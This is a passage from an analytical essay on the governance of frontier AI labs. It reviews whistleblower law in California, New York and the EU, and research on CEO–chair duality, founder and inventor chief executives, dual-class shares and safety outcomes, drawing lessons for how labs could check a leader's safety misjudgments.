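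Evaluators may also make staff less candid. A researcher who knows that an outsider is reading the company's messages might stop writing down half-formed worries, and the safety team wouldn't see them either. Anthropic encourages staff to talk openly, which helps a little. OpenAI's confirmation rule may also help, since it keeps a stray remark from going straight into a public report, but it gives management a say over which remarks are published. Neither approach protects an employee whose manager resents the conversation, so that protection has to come from employment law. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October is unlikely to have reassured staff.

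### Legal protection for staff who object

California and New York are the only American jurisdictions with enforceable obligations on developers of the most advanced models, according to Just Security. Neither state's law lets a regulator halt a deployment. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, can still help correct a safety misjudgment because it protects some of the people who might report one.

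SB 53 bars a developer from retaliating against a covered employee who reports a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. It also bars contracts and policies that prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as one in which a model helps with a biological weapon or evades its developer's control.

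If the company punishes an employee for making a report, the employee can sue. They have to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues and, if the employee wins, to pay their legal costs.

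SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and responses with the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter. An employee who believes in good faith that a model poses a catastrophic danger can use this channel even if nobody has broken a rule, whereas Anthropic's own channel is for violations of its policy.

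That provision matters because an honest mistake often isn't a violation. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. So an employee who disagrees with a sincere chief executive will usually have to base a report on the danger itself, which is hard if the only complaint is that the tests were too weak to reveal anything. A quarterly report to directors may also arrive after the company has released the model. And the law withholds a report from an officer only if the report accuses that officer of wrongdoing, so a chief executive who is merely mistaken can read it.

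The biggest gap is in who is covered. SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester clearly qualifies, but an engineer who notices that the training data contains near-copies of the safety test may not, even though that engineer could be the only person who knows. Contractors don't qualify, and neither do embedded evaluators, who work for someone else.

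New York's RAISE Act won't fill this gap. It doesn't take effect until January 2027 and has no whistleblower protections. But New York's general whistleblower law, already in force, is broader than SB 53 in one respect. It protects employees in any job, former employees and individual contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must normally try to tell their employer before going to a public body. An engineer at a lab's New York office may be better protected than a colleague doing the same work in San Francisco, though California's general law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking.

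In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and lets them report directly to the authorities. Companies with at least 50 workers need an internal reporting channel and must normally respond to a report within three months. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, so a badly inadequate assessment could be a breach even if the chief executive sincerely believed it. European law is therefore better suited to safety misjudgments than SB 53. However, the directive works through each member country's employment law, so it is unlikely to help researchers in the United States, where most of the people who train these models work.

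SSI could escape much of SB 53 too. The ban on retaliation covers any company that has started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which SSI will probably do soon if it hasn't already. But a developer must run an anonymous reporting channel only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. SSI has almost nothing to sell, so it could train an extremely capable model without having to give its researchers any formal way to tell the board that they think Sutskever is wrong.

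## Whether separating chief executive and chair changes results

Stewardship theory predicts that companies do better when one person is both chief executive and chair, and agency theory predicts that they do worse. Researchers have tested this many times because listed companies publish who holds each post and many combine the two. At the end of 2025, 46 percent of S&P 500 companies did so, according to Tellez's *CEO Tenure is More Important than the CEO-Chair Debate*, a March 2026 memorandum from FCLTGlobal, a nonprofit that promotes long-term investing. Goergen's *CEO Duality* puts the share of listed British companies at about 15 percent, and Germany bans the arrangement.

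### The average effect

Dalton, Daily and colleagues (1998), in *Meta-analytic reviews of board composition, leadership structure, and financial performance*, pooled the results of 31 studies of board leadership, covering 69 samples and 12,915 observations. They found little evidence that separating the roles of chief executive and chair systematically changed financial results, regardless of company size or whether performance was measured by profit or share price. But they had concentrated on Fortune 500 companies, and Bosner (2007) points out in *Board Composition, Structure, And Financial Performance* that they doubted how far their findings applied to other companies.

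Unlike Dalton and colleagues, Rhoades, Rechner and Sundaramurthy (2001) found in *A Meta‐analysis of Board Leadership Structure and Financial Performance* that an independent leadership structure significantly influenced performance, though the relationship varied with the context of the study. Their analysis used 22 samples covering 5,751 companies, a smaller pool than Dalton and colleagues used, and later work has mostly supported the findings of Dalton and colleagues.

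*CEO Duality* (Krause, Semadeni and Cannella, 2014) is the standard review of research on duality, in which one person is both chief executive and chair. A third of the performance studies it covered found no relationship. About 17 percent found that duality hurt performance, and the same share found that it helped. The rest found an effect only in some circumstances, with 19 percent reporting a benefit and 14 percent a harm. If duality never mattered, roughly one study in twenty should find a significant effect by chance. Far more did, so either duality has different effects in different companies or many of the studies have flaws. Krause, Semadeni and Cannella thought boards should remain free to choose whether to combine the roles.

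Yu (2022), in *CEO Duality and Firm Performance*, reviewed 314 studies and also found mixed results. Tellez compared returns on invested capital over ten years, which gives slow effects more time to appear, and found no statistically significant difference between companies that separate the roles and those that combine them. The average effect on financial results is therefore probably close to zero, which counts against the simple version of either theory.

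### Why the studies disagree

Companies often choose who chairs the board based on past results. Many new chief executives start under a separate chair, usually their predecessor, and become chair themselves if they do well. Management researchers call this "passing the baton". A study that compares companies at a single point in time may therefore be comparing proven chief executives with newcomers who are still being tested. Readers could easily conclude that combining the roles caused success that actually came first.

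Following the same company over time creates the opposite problem. Boards tend to give the chief executive the chair after unusually good years, which are partly luck, so results will usually slip afterward whatever the board does.

*The influence of learning and bargaining on CEO–chair duality* (Jayaraman, Nanda and Ryan, 2021) uses more than 18,000 yearly observations of companies and follows some chief executives for over two decades. In the raw figures, performance dropped significantly after a chief executive became chair. But relative to companies that had done equally well beforehand and had not changed their leadership structure, these companies' profits did not decline. Their share returns held up for two years and then fell behind.

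That later decline appeared in industries where the companies closely resemble one another, and where the chief executive had co-opted the board. It did not appear in more varied industries, where a board has few good comparisons and learns more by watching its own chief executive. AI is probably one of these more varied industries. But a board that sees a few years of strong sales learns that the chief executive can run a business, and may learn nothing about that person's judgment of dangerous models.

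Findings also differ because studies measure different things. Annual profit, market value and share returns can move separately. If investors already think combining the roles is harmful, the share price will be low from the start, and later returns can look normal. Yu attributes the conflicting findings to differences in measures, research design, sampling and the handling of selection. The research also covers few small companies, which limits how far it applies to a company like SSI.

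Investors seem to think the value of separating chief executive and chair depends on the company. Goergen and two colleagues studied how the market reacted when S&P 500 companies first disclosed their reasons for combining or separating the jobs. The market reacted badly when large, complex companies defended combining the jobs as "unified leadership", but well when small, fast-growing or high-tech companies gave the same reason. The biggest AI labs are complex, fast-growing and high-tech, so the finding doesn't give a clear prediction for them.

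### Three kinds of separation

*Apprentice, Departure, and Demotion* (Krause and Semadeni, 2013) examines 309 separations of the chief executive and chair roles at S&P 1500 companies between 2003 and 2005. Krause and Semadeni suspected that earlier research had grouped together quite different kinds of separation.

| Kind | What happens | Number | Reversed the next year | Effect on later results |
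|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice | The leader stays as chair and a successor becomes chief executive | 201 | 28 percent | Almost none |
| Departure | The leader goes and two new people take the jobs | 77 | 17 percent | Almost none |
| Demotion | The leader stays as chief executive and an independent director becomes chair | 31 | 10 percent | Good after poor results, bad after strong ones |

Demotion is the only form of separation that puts a new supervisor over a sitting leader, and the only one that had an effect beyond that of changing the chief executive. After a bad year, a demotion reversed a company's annual share return by 140 percent, so a company whose value had fallen by 4 percent could expect to gain about 6 percent the next year. After a good year, a demotion was associated with a sharp fall. Semadeni advised boards to leave the arrangement alone if it was working.

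The demotion results come from 31 companies, so a few unusual cases could have changed them a lot. Companies also tend to recover from bad years and slip back from good ones without any change of leadership. Krause and Semadeni saw only the usual amount of this after the other two kinds of separation, which suggests that demotion had an effect. But boards that demote a chief executive may be making other changes at the same time.

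Even if Semadeni's rule of waiting for poor results before separating the roles is right for profits, it is dangerous for safety, because it works only if the poor results are survivable. Boeing's board took the chair from Muilenburg in October 2019, after both 737 MAX crashes. An AI lab whose leader has misjudged a model may be having its best year ever because the model sells well, and directors following Semadeni's rule would leave that leader in both roles.

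### Powerful chief executives and variable results

Companies with the same average results can also differ in how widely those results vary. In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005), Adams, Almeida and Ferreira assume that even well-meaning managers make errors of judgment. When several executives have to agree, a bad idea goes ahead only if all of them misjudge it. When one person decides, nobody else moderates that person's best and worst ideas. The company should therefore have more very good results and more very bad ones, even if its average is the same.

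The idea that requiring several people to agree lets fewer bad plans through comes from the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz. If one executive decides alone and mistakes 10 percent of dangerous plans for safe ones, 10 percent of dangerous plans get through. If three such executives must all agree and they make their mistakes independently, the figure falls to 0.1 percent. But requiring agreement also blocks more good plans. If each executive wrongly rejects 10 percent of good plans, the three together will reject 27 percent.

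The benefit of having three executives check a plan depends mostly on their making mistakes independently. If half of each executive's mistakes came from a flawed test that misled all three at once, about 5 percent of dangerous plans would still get through. Adding people who read the same summary of the same test helps much less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

Adams and colleagues studied 336 companies from the 1998 Fortune 500 over the years 1992 to 1999, leaving out financial companies and utilities. They used three signs that a chief executive had unusual power:

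- The chief executive was a founder, which was true in 9 percent of the yearly observations.
- The chief executive was the only company executive on the board (29 percent).
- The chief executive held a concentration of titles (41 percent). This meant being both chair and president, or being chair of a company that had no president or chief operating officer.

The third sign, full concentration of titles, is stricter than CEO duality. In this sample, 86 percent of chief executives chaired their boards, but fewer than half of those met the stricter test.

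The researchers estimated how each company's monthly share return normally moved with the market, then measured how far the actual return differed from that estimate in either direction. They allowed for the company's size, age, debt and industry, the chief executive's shareholding and several other influences. The typical deviation was 18.5 percent larger with a founder in charge and 4.6 percent larger when the chief executive was the only executive on the board. Concentrated titles had a small effect that could easily have been due to chance.

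A founder-led company's monthly share returns varied about 22 percent more over the eight years than those of other companies. Each of the three signs of power was associated with 26 to 40 percent more variation in a company's return on assets, a measure of profit.

In high-discretion industries, where managers have a lot of freedom, all three signs of a chief executive's power, including concentrated titles, went with more variable share returns. In industries such as petroleum, where equipment and regulation limit what a leader can change, power had virtually no effect on that variability. A frontier AI lab surely belongs with the high-discretion industries, because its leader can change the research program or the product within weeks.

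Cause and effect could run the other way, if turbulent companies give their leaders more power. Adams and colleagues checked the timing for one of their measures and found that extreme results tended to follow a chief executive becoming the only insider on the board, but did not predict that change. To test the effect of having a founder in charge, they used the number of founders a company had and whether they had died before 1992. Both affect whether a founder is in charge, but neither should otherwise make the share price more volatile. This method produced a larger estimate of the founder effect. This is reasonably good evidence that power causes variability, though companies whose founders have died may differ from others in ways the researchers could not fully allow for.

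Jayaraman and colleagues later found that company-specific share volatility fell after a chief executive became chair. They think this was because investors had by then learned how good the chief executive was. This finding and the weak result for concentrated titles suggest that the chair's title alone does little to make a company more erratic. Whether the chief executive is a founder, or the only executive on the board, seems to matter more.

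Adams and colleagues found no sign that companies with powerful chief executives did worse on average, and founder-led companies had higher profits and market values. But the sample contained only companies that were in the Fortune 500 in 1998, so any that had collapsed before then were missing. The researchers point out that this should make them underestimate how much more results vary under powerful chief executives. It may also have raised the average for these companies, if powerful chief executives cause more collapses. The finding that their results vary more is therefore more reliable than the finding that their average is no worse.

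The chief executive's role in choosing directors made no difference to variability. The researchers suggest that power over other executives may matter more than power over the board. This is directly relevant to combined leadership, which removes one of those executives. Agency theorists usually want fewer insiders on a board, but this result gives a lab some reason to add one. A chief scientist with a board seat could tell the other directors about a disagreement that the chief executive would never mention.

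### When good results can't make up for a bad one

An investor with shares in a hundred companies has little reason to fear variable results, because they can lose only what they put into each company, and one large success can pay for several failures. People harmed by an AI model can't offset their losses this way. If a leader approves ten models and one causes a catastrophe, the success of the other nine doesn't undo the harm.

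A modest rise in variability can also make extreme outcomes far more likely, which a comparison of averages could miss. Suppose two leaders' outcomes follow bell curves with the same average, but one leader's vary 22 percent more. An outcome two standard deviations below average for the steadier leader is about twice as likely under the other, and one four standard deviations below is about 16 times as likely. These figures don't measure the actual risk at any lab, because the 22 percent comes from share prices and nobody knows whether safety outcomes follow a bell curve.

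Diluting a chief executive's power also makes spectacular success less likely, as Adams and colleagues note. At an AI lab, that success might be a safety method that a committee would have rejected as too strange. It therefore makes sense to dilute the leader's power over decisions that could do irreversible harm, while leaving more freedom over which research ideas to try. A failed experiment uses some computing time but does little other damage, provided the experiment is safe. This split would keep much of the benefit of a bold leader, though no research on CEO duality has tested it.

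### Duality and risk in banks

Banks are a closer comparison to AI labs than most companies are, because a bank's failure can hurt people who never did business with it. Between 2012 and 2017, about half of the 140 largest American bank holding companies had the same person as chief executive and chair. The banks that combined the roles took more risk than the others, on measures that included unpaid loans, capital reserves and how far their shares fell on the worst days.

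The pattern held at banks under ordinary supervision, but there was no significant link at banks that regulators watched more closely because their failure could threaten the financial system. Intensive outside monitoring may have made up for a weaker check inside the bank, which would support the argument for giving internal checks outside backing. However, the closely supervised banks were fewer and larger, so the comparison may have missed a real effect or picked up some other difference between the two groups.

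Evidence from bank failures gives less support to separating the jobs. Among 130 American savings and loan institutions in the 1980s, those with separate chairs were more likely to fail. After the 2008 crisis, researchers found no correlation between one person holding both jobs and a listed bank needing a federal bailout. Selection may again explain some of this, since the board of a troubled bank might split the jobs shortly before the bank fails.

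*The effect of CEO power on bank risk* (2019) reports that American banks were more likely to take risks when they had both a powerful chief executive and a relatively weak balance sheet. Board size and independence did little to limit this risk-taking. If the same holds for AI labs, they should worry most about their leader's judgment when money is short, and shouldn't assume that independent directors will be a sufficient check.

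### From profits to safety

Nearly all these studies measure profit or share price at listed companies, and few measure safety failures. Profit and safety can conflict. If a board delays a dangerous model and the company loses sales, the delay will look like a governance failure in a study of profits. A reckless release will look like a success if the harm falls on outsiders or arrives after the study period ends.

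In *A Process Model of Board Characteristics and Firm Financial Performance*, Hasija, Zaandam and colleagues (2026) combined 139 studies of 45,889 companies and found that the direct links between boards' characteristics and financial performance were too small to mean much. But boards that put monitoring ahead of providing advice and resources may have restrained strategic risk-taking and so hurt performance. That is bad for shareholders, but a lab's safety committee exists partly to restrain risk, so the same restraint there could mean that monitoring works.

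The research also has little bearing on the structure of AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic already have chairs who are not their chief executives, though Anthropic's chair is its chief executive's sister. No study in this literature compares companies whose chief executive also directs the research with companies that divide those jobs. The near-zero average for duality is therefore weak evidence that combining them is harmless.

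Holding the chair does not protect a leader the way a majority of the votes protects a founder, who can use them to replace the board. Emmanuel Faber was both chair and chief executive of Danone, the French food company, when he persuaded 99 percent of its shareholders to write a social purpose into its articles of association in 2020. The next year, after weak results and pressure from activist investors, the company removed him from both jobs. Holding both may have helped Faber push the change through, but it did not keep him in office once he had lost the board's support.

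Tellez found that chief executives who also chair the board stay about three years longer on average. This doesn't prove that chairing the board keeps them in office, because successful leaders are more likely both to become chair and to stay. But the longer a leader stays, the longer their mistaken beliefs can affect whom the lab hires and which tests it runs.

Whether boards replace chief executives who do badly is a more useful measure than profit, and there is British evidence on it. A 1992 code of practice recommended separating the jobs of chief executive and chair, among other changes. Jayaraman and colleagues recount that chief executives who performed poorly then became more likely to lose their jobs, especially at companies that had adopted the code. Later research attributed the improvement in companies' performance to the independent directors they had added and found no effect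 from splitting the jobs.

*Meta-analysis on board independence and CEO duality* (Peng, Mutlu and van Essen, 2025), which covers 84 studies of Chinese companies, similarly found that companies with more independent boards performed better, but found no strong evidence that having one person as both chief executive and chair hurt performance. American studies have generally not found that benefit from independent boards, so adding independent directors is not certain to help either. Still, a lab that could make only one of the two changes would probably do better to add directors who don't depend on the chief executive than to give someone else the title of chair. Those directors would also need evidence about the models, because a board can see poor financial performance in the accounts, but a safety misjudgment may not appear there until it has caused harm.

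## Whether founders and technical experts take different risks

Adams and colleagues found that company results varied more when a founder was in charge than when the chief executive merely held several titles. Later researchers have tried to explain this by studying how founders forecast, spend and borrow, and a few have counted injuries and product recalls. Hardly any have studied how well founders judge technical danger, so most of this evidence applies to AI labs only by analogy.

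### Overconfidence

*Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?* (Lee, Hwang and Chen, 2017) compared founders who ran S&P 1500 companies with chief executives who had not founded theirs. All four signs of overconfidence it measured were more common among founders. Founders wrote more optimistic posts on Twitter and spoke more optimistically when presenting results to investors. They were more likely to forecast earnings that turned out to be too high. They were also more likely to use their stock options in a way that implied they thought the shares were underpriced.

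Optimistic language is weak evidence of what a founder believes, because the founder may just be promoting the company. Holding on to stock options is stronger evidence. An option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price, so it is worth using once the market price rises above that. Most chief executives have too much of their wealth in one company, which gives them good reason to cash in their options as soon as they can. One who keeps holding them is betting personal money on a further rise. Founders who do this presumably believe what they tell investors, but a director can't infer from their sincerity whether they are right.

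Investors seemed unaware of the bias, according to Lee and colleagues, and part-time directors may be no better at allowing for it. A lab's board could ask the leader to predict the result of each major safety test, then compare the predictions with what happened. Overconfidence about earnings may not carry over to safety, so the board would need this separate record. Some founders of AI labs warn publicly that AI could be catastrophic, but they could still be too optimistic about their own models.

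In *Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?*, Tang, Li and Liu (2016) used a large survey of Chinese chief executives. They found that founders took more risks than hired chief executives, and attributed this to overconfidence. The difference was smaller among younger chief executives, and at companies that faced less uncertainty and had easier access to resources. A frontier AI lab has plenty of money but faces extreme uncertainty, so it is hard to say whether the difference would be larger or smaller there.

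The link was also weaker when the chief executive chaired the board, which is odd if the chair simply gives a founder more power. Tang and colleagues thought that conditions like this one affected how overconfident a chief executive became. A founder who chairs the board has to run its meetings and hear the directors out, which might make them less overconfident. But the gap between founders and hired chief executives could also narrow because the hired ones take more risks when they chair the board. The title may give them a lot more freedom, while a founder usually dominates the company with or without it. If that is what happened, making a founder the chair would not restrain them.

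### Bold research and cautious borrowing

Lawrence, Nishikawa and Upadhyay (2024), in *Do firms led by founders take higher risk?*, found that founder-led companies had higher operational risk but lower financial risk. Operational risk comes from what a company does, such as betting on research that may fail, while financial risk comes from how it funds itself, such as borrowing money that it must repay even after a bad year.

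*Three Essays on Risks of Firms Led by Founder-CEOs* (Nishikawa, 2020), a doctoral dissertation that includes an earlier version of the study, gives the size of the differences. It uses about 11,400 yearly observations of S&P 1500 companies from 2001 to 2014, a tenth of them from companies led by a founder. After allowing for size, age, industry and several other influences, founder-led companies spent about 25 percent more on research relative to their size, and their operating income was about 45 percent more sensitive to changes in sales. But they had about 12 percent less debt and kept about 12 percent more cash and other short-term assets relative to their short-term bills. Their share prices were 6 to 8 percent more volatile, so investors evidently thought the added risk from research outweighed the lower financial risk.

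Nishikawa suggests that founders are emotionally attached to their companies and avoid anything that could destroy them. Bankruptcy can end a founder's life's work, which is a greater loss than the money spent on a failed project. If this is right, a safety-minded founder might be equally cautious about a dangerous model, but only if the founder recognizes the danger. A loan agreement states how much the company owes and when, but a founder who sincerely thinks a model is harmless has no similar document showing the risk. Choosing a training method or releasing a model is also an operational decision, the kind in which founders take more risk.

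AI labs may not even share the financial caution of the founder-led companies in this sample. Anthropic has committed to spend far more on computing power than the money it has in hand. A lab with disappointing revenue would have to pay for such commitments or renegotiate them, even though they aren't loans.

Nishikawa's results conflict with the Chinese survey on the effect of a founder chairing the board. Companies whose founders also chaired the board had more volatile share prices than companies whose founders didn't, though they also kept more short-term assets. A founder owning at least half a percent of the company made no clear difference after accounting for other influences. The two studies come from different countries, and share-price volatility reflects investors' reactions as well as the company's actions, so a lab can't rely on either study to decide whether its founder should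 be chair.

### When a founder dies or falls ill

The best-known evidence in favor of founders comes from the stock market. Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, studied 2,327 large American companies from 1992 to 2002, of which 361 had a founder in charge for at least part of that time. An investor who put equal amounts into each founder-led company would have beaten a standard benchmark by 8.3 percent a year, or by 4.4 percent after allowing for differences between the companies and their leaders. The founder-led companies also spent up to 22 percent more on research and up to 38 percent more on buildings and equipment.

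However, founders are more likely to stay when their company has good prospects, so their presence may reflect its success rather than cause it. Fahlenbrach tried to address this with a method like that of Adams and colleagues, based on whether the company bore its founder's name when it listed and whether it was incorporated before 1940, in which case the founder was almost certainly dead. But Fahlenbrach could apply it only to investment and market value, not to share returns, so the 4.4 percent is still just a correlation.

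Fitzgerald (2022), in *'Til death do us part*, came closer to a real experiment. Fitzgerald identified 212 listed American companies that lost a founder chief executive to death or serious illness between 1981 and 2011, and paired each with a company of similar size in the same industry whose founder stayed in charge. Before the loss, the two groups were alike in nearly everything Fitzgerald measured, but the founders who died or fell ill were about six years older. The timing of a death or illness generally doesn't depend on the company's prospects, so differences that appeared afterward were probably due to losing the founder.

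Companies that lost their founder later patented about 10 percent fewer inventions of their own, although they spent as much on research as before and other inventors cited their patents just as often. Most of the decline came three or more years after the change. The new chief executives made up for it in other ways. They were 50 percent more likely to buy another company in a given year, often to get its technology, and they used about 12 percent more debt. Neither profitability nor market value differed significantly between the two groups.

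The higher debt under successors supports Lawrence and colleagues' finding that founders are financially cautious. The equal research spending doesn't fit Fahlenbrach's result, perhaps because companies with a lot of research to do tend to keep their founders. The drop in patents is good evidence for part of the case for technical founders, because it suggests they know something about getting results from researchers that a successor can't quickly learn. But it isn't evidence that they can tell which results are dangerous.

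Fitzgerald's findings about senior staff are more worrying. Founder-led companies were almost twice as likely as successor-led ones to lose an executive in a given year. Their top teams had about five people, roughly one fewer than successors' teams. Fitzgerald connects this with founders' habit of keeping decisions to themselves. The figures don't record why anyone left, but every departure, including that of one of SSI's three founders, removes someone with the knowledge and standing to tell the founder that a plan is unsafe.

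The comparison may also make founders look better than they are. The comparison group included only companies that kept their founder as chief executive for at least three more years. That excludes founders who soon caused a disaster and lost the job, or whose mistakes destroyed the company. Fitzgerald got similar results when requiring two years or five, but those rules also exclude founders who failed early.

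Acquisitions also offer evidence about founders' judgment because, like releases, they are single large decisions that the leader argues for and outsiders can grade later. In Fitzgerald's sample, the buyer's shares rose by an average of 2.1 percent around the announcement when a hired chief executive made the deal, and fell by 0.3 percent when a founder did. But *CEO Power and Acquisition Performance* (Wang, 2022) combined 85 studies to test eleven signs of a chief executive's power, and being a founder was not among those that significantly predicted how acquisitions turned out. Founders probably aren't consistently better or worse at this kind of decision.

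### Founder control and unequal votes

Many of the founders in the studies above ran their companies without controlling the votes. Founders who do have control usually get it from shares that carry more votes than the public's. Such shares used to be rare when companies went public. In *Initial Public Offerings*, Ritter (2026) counts one American company with unequal votes among the 71 that listed in 1980, but 37 of 90 in 2025, including 15 of the 31 technology companies. SpaceX made the largest listing on record in June 2026, and Elon Musk owns about 42 percent of the company but has more than 80 percent of the votes.

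Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, also compares how the shares did over the three years after listing. In the table, "similar companies" are established companies with comparable market values and ratios of book value to market value.

| Companies listed 1980–2024 | Number | Average three-year return | Compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, unequal votes | 309 | 42.7 percent | 18.6 points better |
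| Technology, equal votes | 3,025 | 19.7 percent | 2.4 points worse |
| Other industries, unequal votes | 615 | 22.9 percent | 12.1 points worse |
| Other industries, equal votes | 5,304 | 17.0 percent | 13.8 points worse |

Unequal votes were associated with much better returns among technology companies and made little difference elsewhere. *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* (2026), by the share-index compiler MSCI, is less favorable. It compares 30 companies whose controlling holders had more votes than their financial stake would justify with 30 that had a single class of shares. All had raised at least $1 billion when they listed between 2011 and 2021. The median company with unequal votes trailed the American market by 22.4 percentage points a year, and the median company with equal votes trailed it by 16.

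The two sources cover different companies and periods, and they use different kinds of average. If nine out of ten companies lose half their value and the tenth gains 900 percent, the mean return is a 45 percent gain, but the median is a 50 percent loss. A few enormous successes could therefore produce Ritter's figures even if the typical founder-controlled company did badly.

MSCI's figures for large losses suggest that founder control may go with more extreme results. Among the companies with complete price data, 19 of the 24 with unequal voting rights fell more than 70 percent from their peak at some point, compared with 11 of the 22 with equal voting rights. Some of that gap could be chance because the sample is small, and many of the companies listed during the boom of 2019 to 2021. Still, the gap fits the finding of Adams and colleagues that results vary more under founders.

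In *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, two of those researchers, Adams and Ferreira (2026), later examined about 3,300 companies that listed between 2000 and 2025 and reviewed earlier research. They consider the evidence inconclusive on whether unequal voting rights raise or lower a company's value. Founders were in charge in about 40 percent of the yearly observations at companies with unequal voting rights and 29 percent at the others, but the two groups' boards were similar in size, independence and age.

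They also found no evidence that unequal voting rights keep chief executives in office longer. When companies replaced the chief executive who had taken them public, those with unequal votes did so after an average of 3.95 years, and the others after 4.66. But among companies still listed seven years later, 75 percent of founders at those with unequal votes were still chief executive, compared with 67 percent at the others. The averages include both founders who wanted to leave and those who were forced out, so they don't show whether a board could remove a founder who wanted to stay, which is what would matter after a safety misjudgment.

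Adams and Ferreira describe theories in which unequal voting rights make it easier to replace a founder. If a small block of shares carries control, a more capable buyer can take over by buying that block instead of most of the company. But the founder has to agree to sell, and a founder who is sincerely wrong about a model will think the company is already in the best hands.

They write that an arrangement that protects the right visionaries "will protect the wrong ones as well". They quote Musk, who sought more control of Tesla because he didn't "feel comfortable building a robot army here and then being ousted". If the robots are that dangerous, that is also a reason to let someone remove the person in charge of them.

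Lichtenberg cites Ritter's figures for technology companies in describing Anthropic's listing, but Anthropic is unusual. Its trust elects most of the board, and its co-founders can keep the controlling share of the general vote even if they give away 98 percent of their stock. This voting arrangement separates their power from their wealth more completely than ordinary founder shares do. It reduces their financial incentive to release a model, but also how much they would personally lose if the release went badly.

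### Recalls and injuries

Product recalls are a more relevant test than share prices, which are a poor measure of whether people got hurt. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, studied how chief executives' pay affected recalls. According to a summary by NC State ERM Initiative, the sample was makers of food, drinks and medical devices regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. Companies that paid a larger share of the chief executive's compensation in stock options were more likely to have a recall afterward, and had more recalls. Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016) quotes a press report that raising options from 25 to 75 percent of pay increased the probability of a recall by 35 percent.

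Stock options reward a chief executive when the share price rises but cost them nothing when it falls, because the holder can choose not to exercise them. Boards grant options to encourage boldness. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) explains that chief executives are thought to be naturally cautious because they could lose their income, reputation and job if an initiative fails.

Wowak and colleagues found that the link between stock options and product recalls was weaker when the chief executive was a founder. This suggests that founders respond less to this kind of pay, perhaps because they already own so much stock that they lose heavily when the price falls. It doesn't show that founders had fewer recalls. For example, if more options raised the yearly chance of a recall from 10 to 14 percent under hired chief executives and from 15 to 16 percent under founders, the link would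 be weaker for founders even though their products would be recalled more often.

Changing a founder's pay probably can't do much about the founder's safety misjudgments, because even a leader with everything to lose can make a sincere mistake. For example, Stockton Rush, the founder of OceanGate, was aboard the company's submersible when it imploded in 2023.

Research on workplace injuries examines overconfidence rather than founders, and its findings conflict. Chen, Ofosu and colleagues (2023), in *Does CEO overconfidence affect workplace safety?*, found higher injury rates under overconfident chief executives and attributed them to heavier workloads and a poor safety culture. The effect was stronger at companies that concentrated decisions at headquarters and weaker where corporate governance was more effective or labor unions were stronger, so other people's power seems to have offset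 some of the leader's misjudgment.

Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues (2018), in *Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents*, found instead that companies with overconfident chief executives had fewer industrial accidents between 1992 and 2015. They attribute this to these leaders spending too much on equipment and research, since new machines are usually safer than old ones. The benefit was greatest at companies short of cash, where other chief executives would have cut back. It shrank after a 2002 law and new stock exchange rules made boards more independent and restrained that spending.

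Both could be right if overconfident leaders buy safer machines and also overwork the people who use them. An AI lab with such a leader would get the overwork without much of the benefit, because a larger model, unlike many new machines, doesn't come with better safeguards unless somebody develops them. Lee's and Chen's results together don't show that founders cause more injuries, because founders differ from other chief executives in many ways besides overconfidence.

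A powerful leader can also make a company safer. In Claims Journal (2026), researchers describe a study of chief executives who had lived through natural disasters early in life. Their companies had fewer injuries, and the link was strongest where the chief executive had more power relative to the board. Power seems to give a leader's attitude to danger more influence, whether careful or careless. This is a reason to examine closely who leads a lab, though the same power leaves fewer people able to correct a careful leader's mistakes.

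Some evidence also suggests that attention from other people improves safety. Zhang (2025), in *Essays on Corporate Social Responsibility*, found that injuries rose when a company's shareholders were distracted and fell when its top management included a general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. Nishikawa found that founder-led companies were less likely to face lawsuits, which might be a sign of care, but lawsuits are a poor measure of safety because companies can also be sued over matters such as contracts.

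### Technical experts in charge

Founders aren't always technical experts. Some supplied money or salesmanship, and others did their technical work decades ago. Emdad Islam and Jason Zein studied technical experience more directly in *Inventor CEOs* (2020). They counted chief executives with patents in their own names as inventors, and found that about one in four American high-technology companies was led by one.

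Companies led by inventors produced better inventions, especially when the chief executive had been an important inventor. While an inventor was in charge, the company filed more patents, and more valuable ones, in the technical fields where that person had worked. Islam and Zein think inventors are better at choosing and carrying out projects close to their own experience. They tested this using changes of chief executive unrelated to the company's prospects, but such changes are rare, and Fitzgerald notes that an earlier version of the study had only 15 involving inventors.

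This is the closest thing to direct evidence that technical leaders favor their own field. That is mostly good for their companies, because the extra patents were valuable. But a patent's value depends on what an invention can do, so valuable patents don't show that these leaders are good at judging what might go wrong. A leader known for one training method may see promising uses for it that others miss, but may also trust it too much. If that leader controls both research and strategy, they also decide how much money and computing power goes to rival methods, including those that might expose a flaw in the favored one.

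*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Danielle Li, 2017) found both effects among scientists reviewing grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers were better informed about research in their own area, but also more biased about it. Overall, their knowledge improved decisions slightly more than their bias worsened them. A lab could get most of the benefit of such knowledge by giving its technical leader a strong say in judging a method, while requiring agreement from someone who has not built a career on that method.

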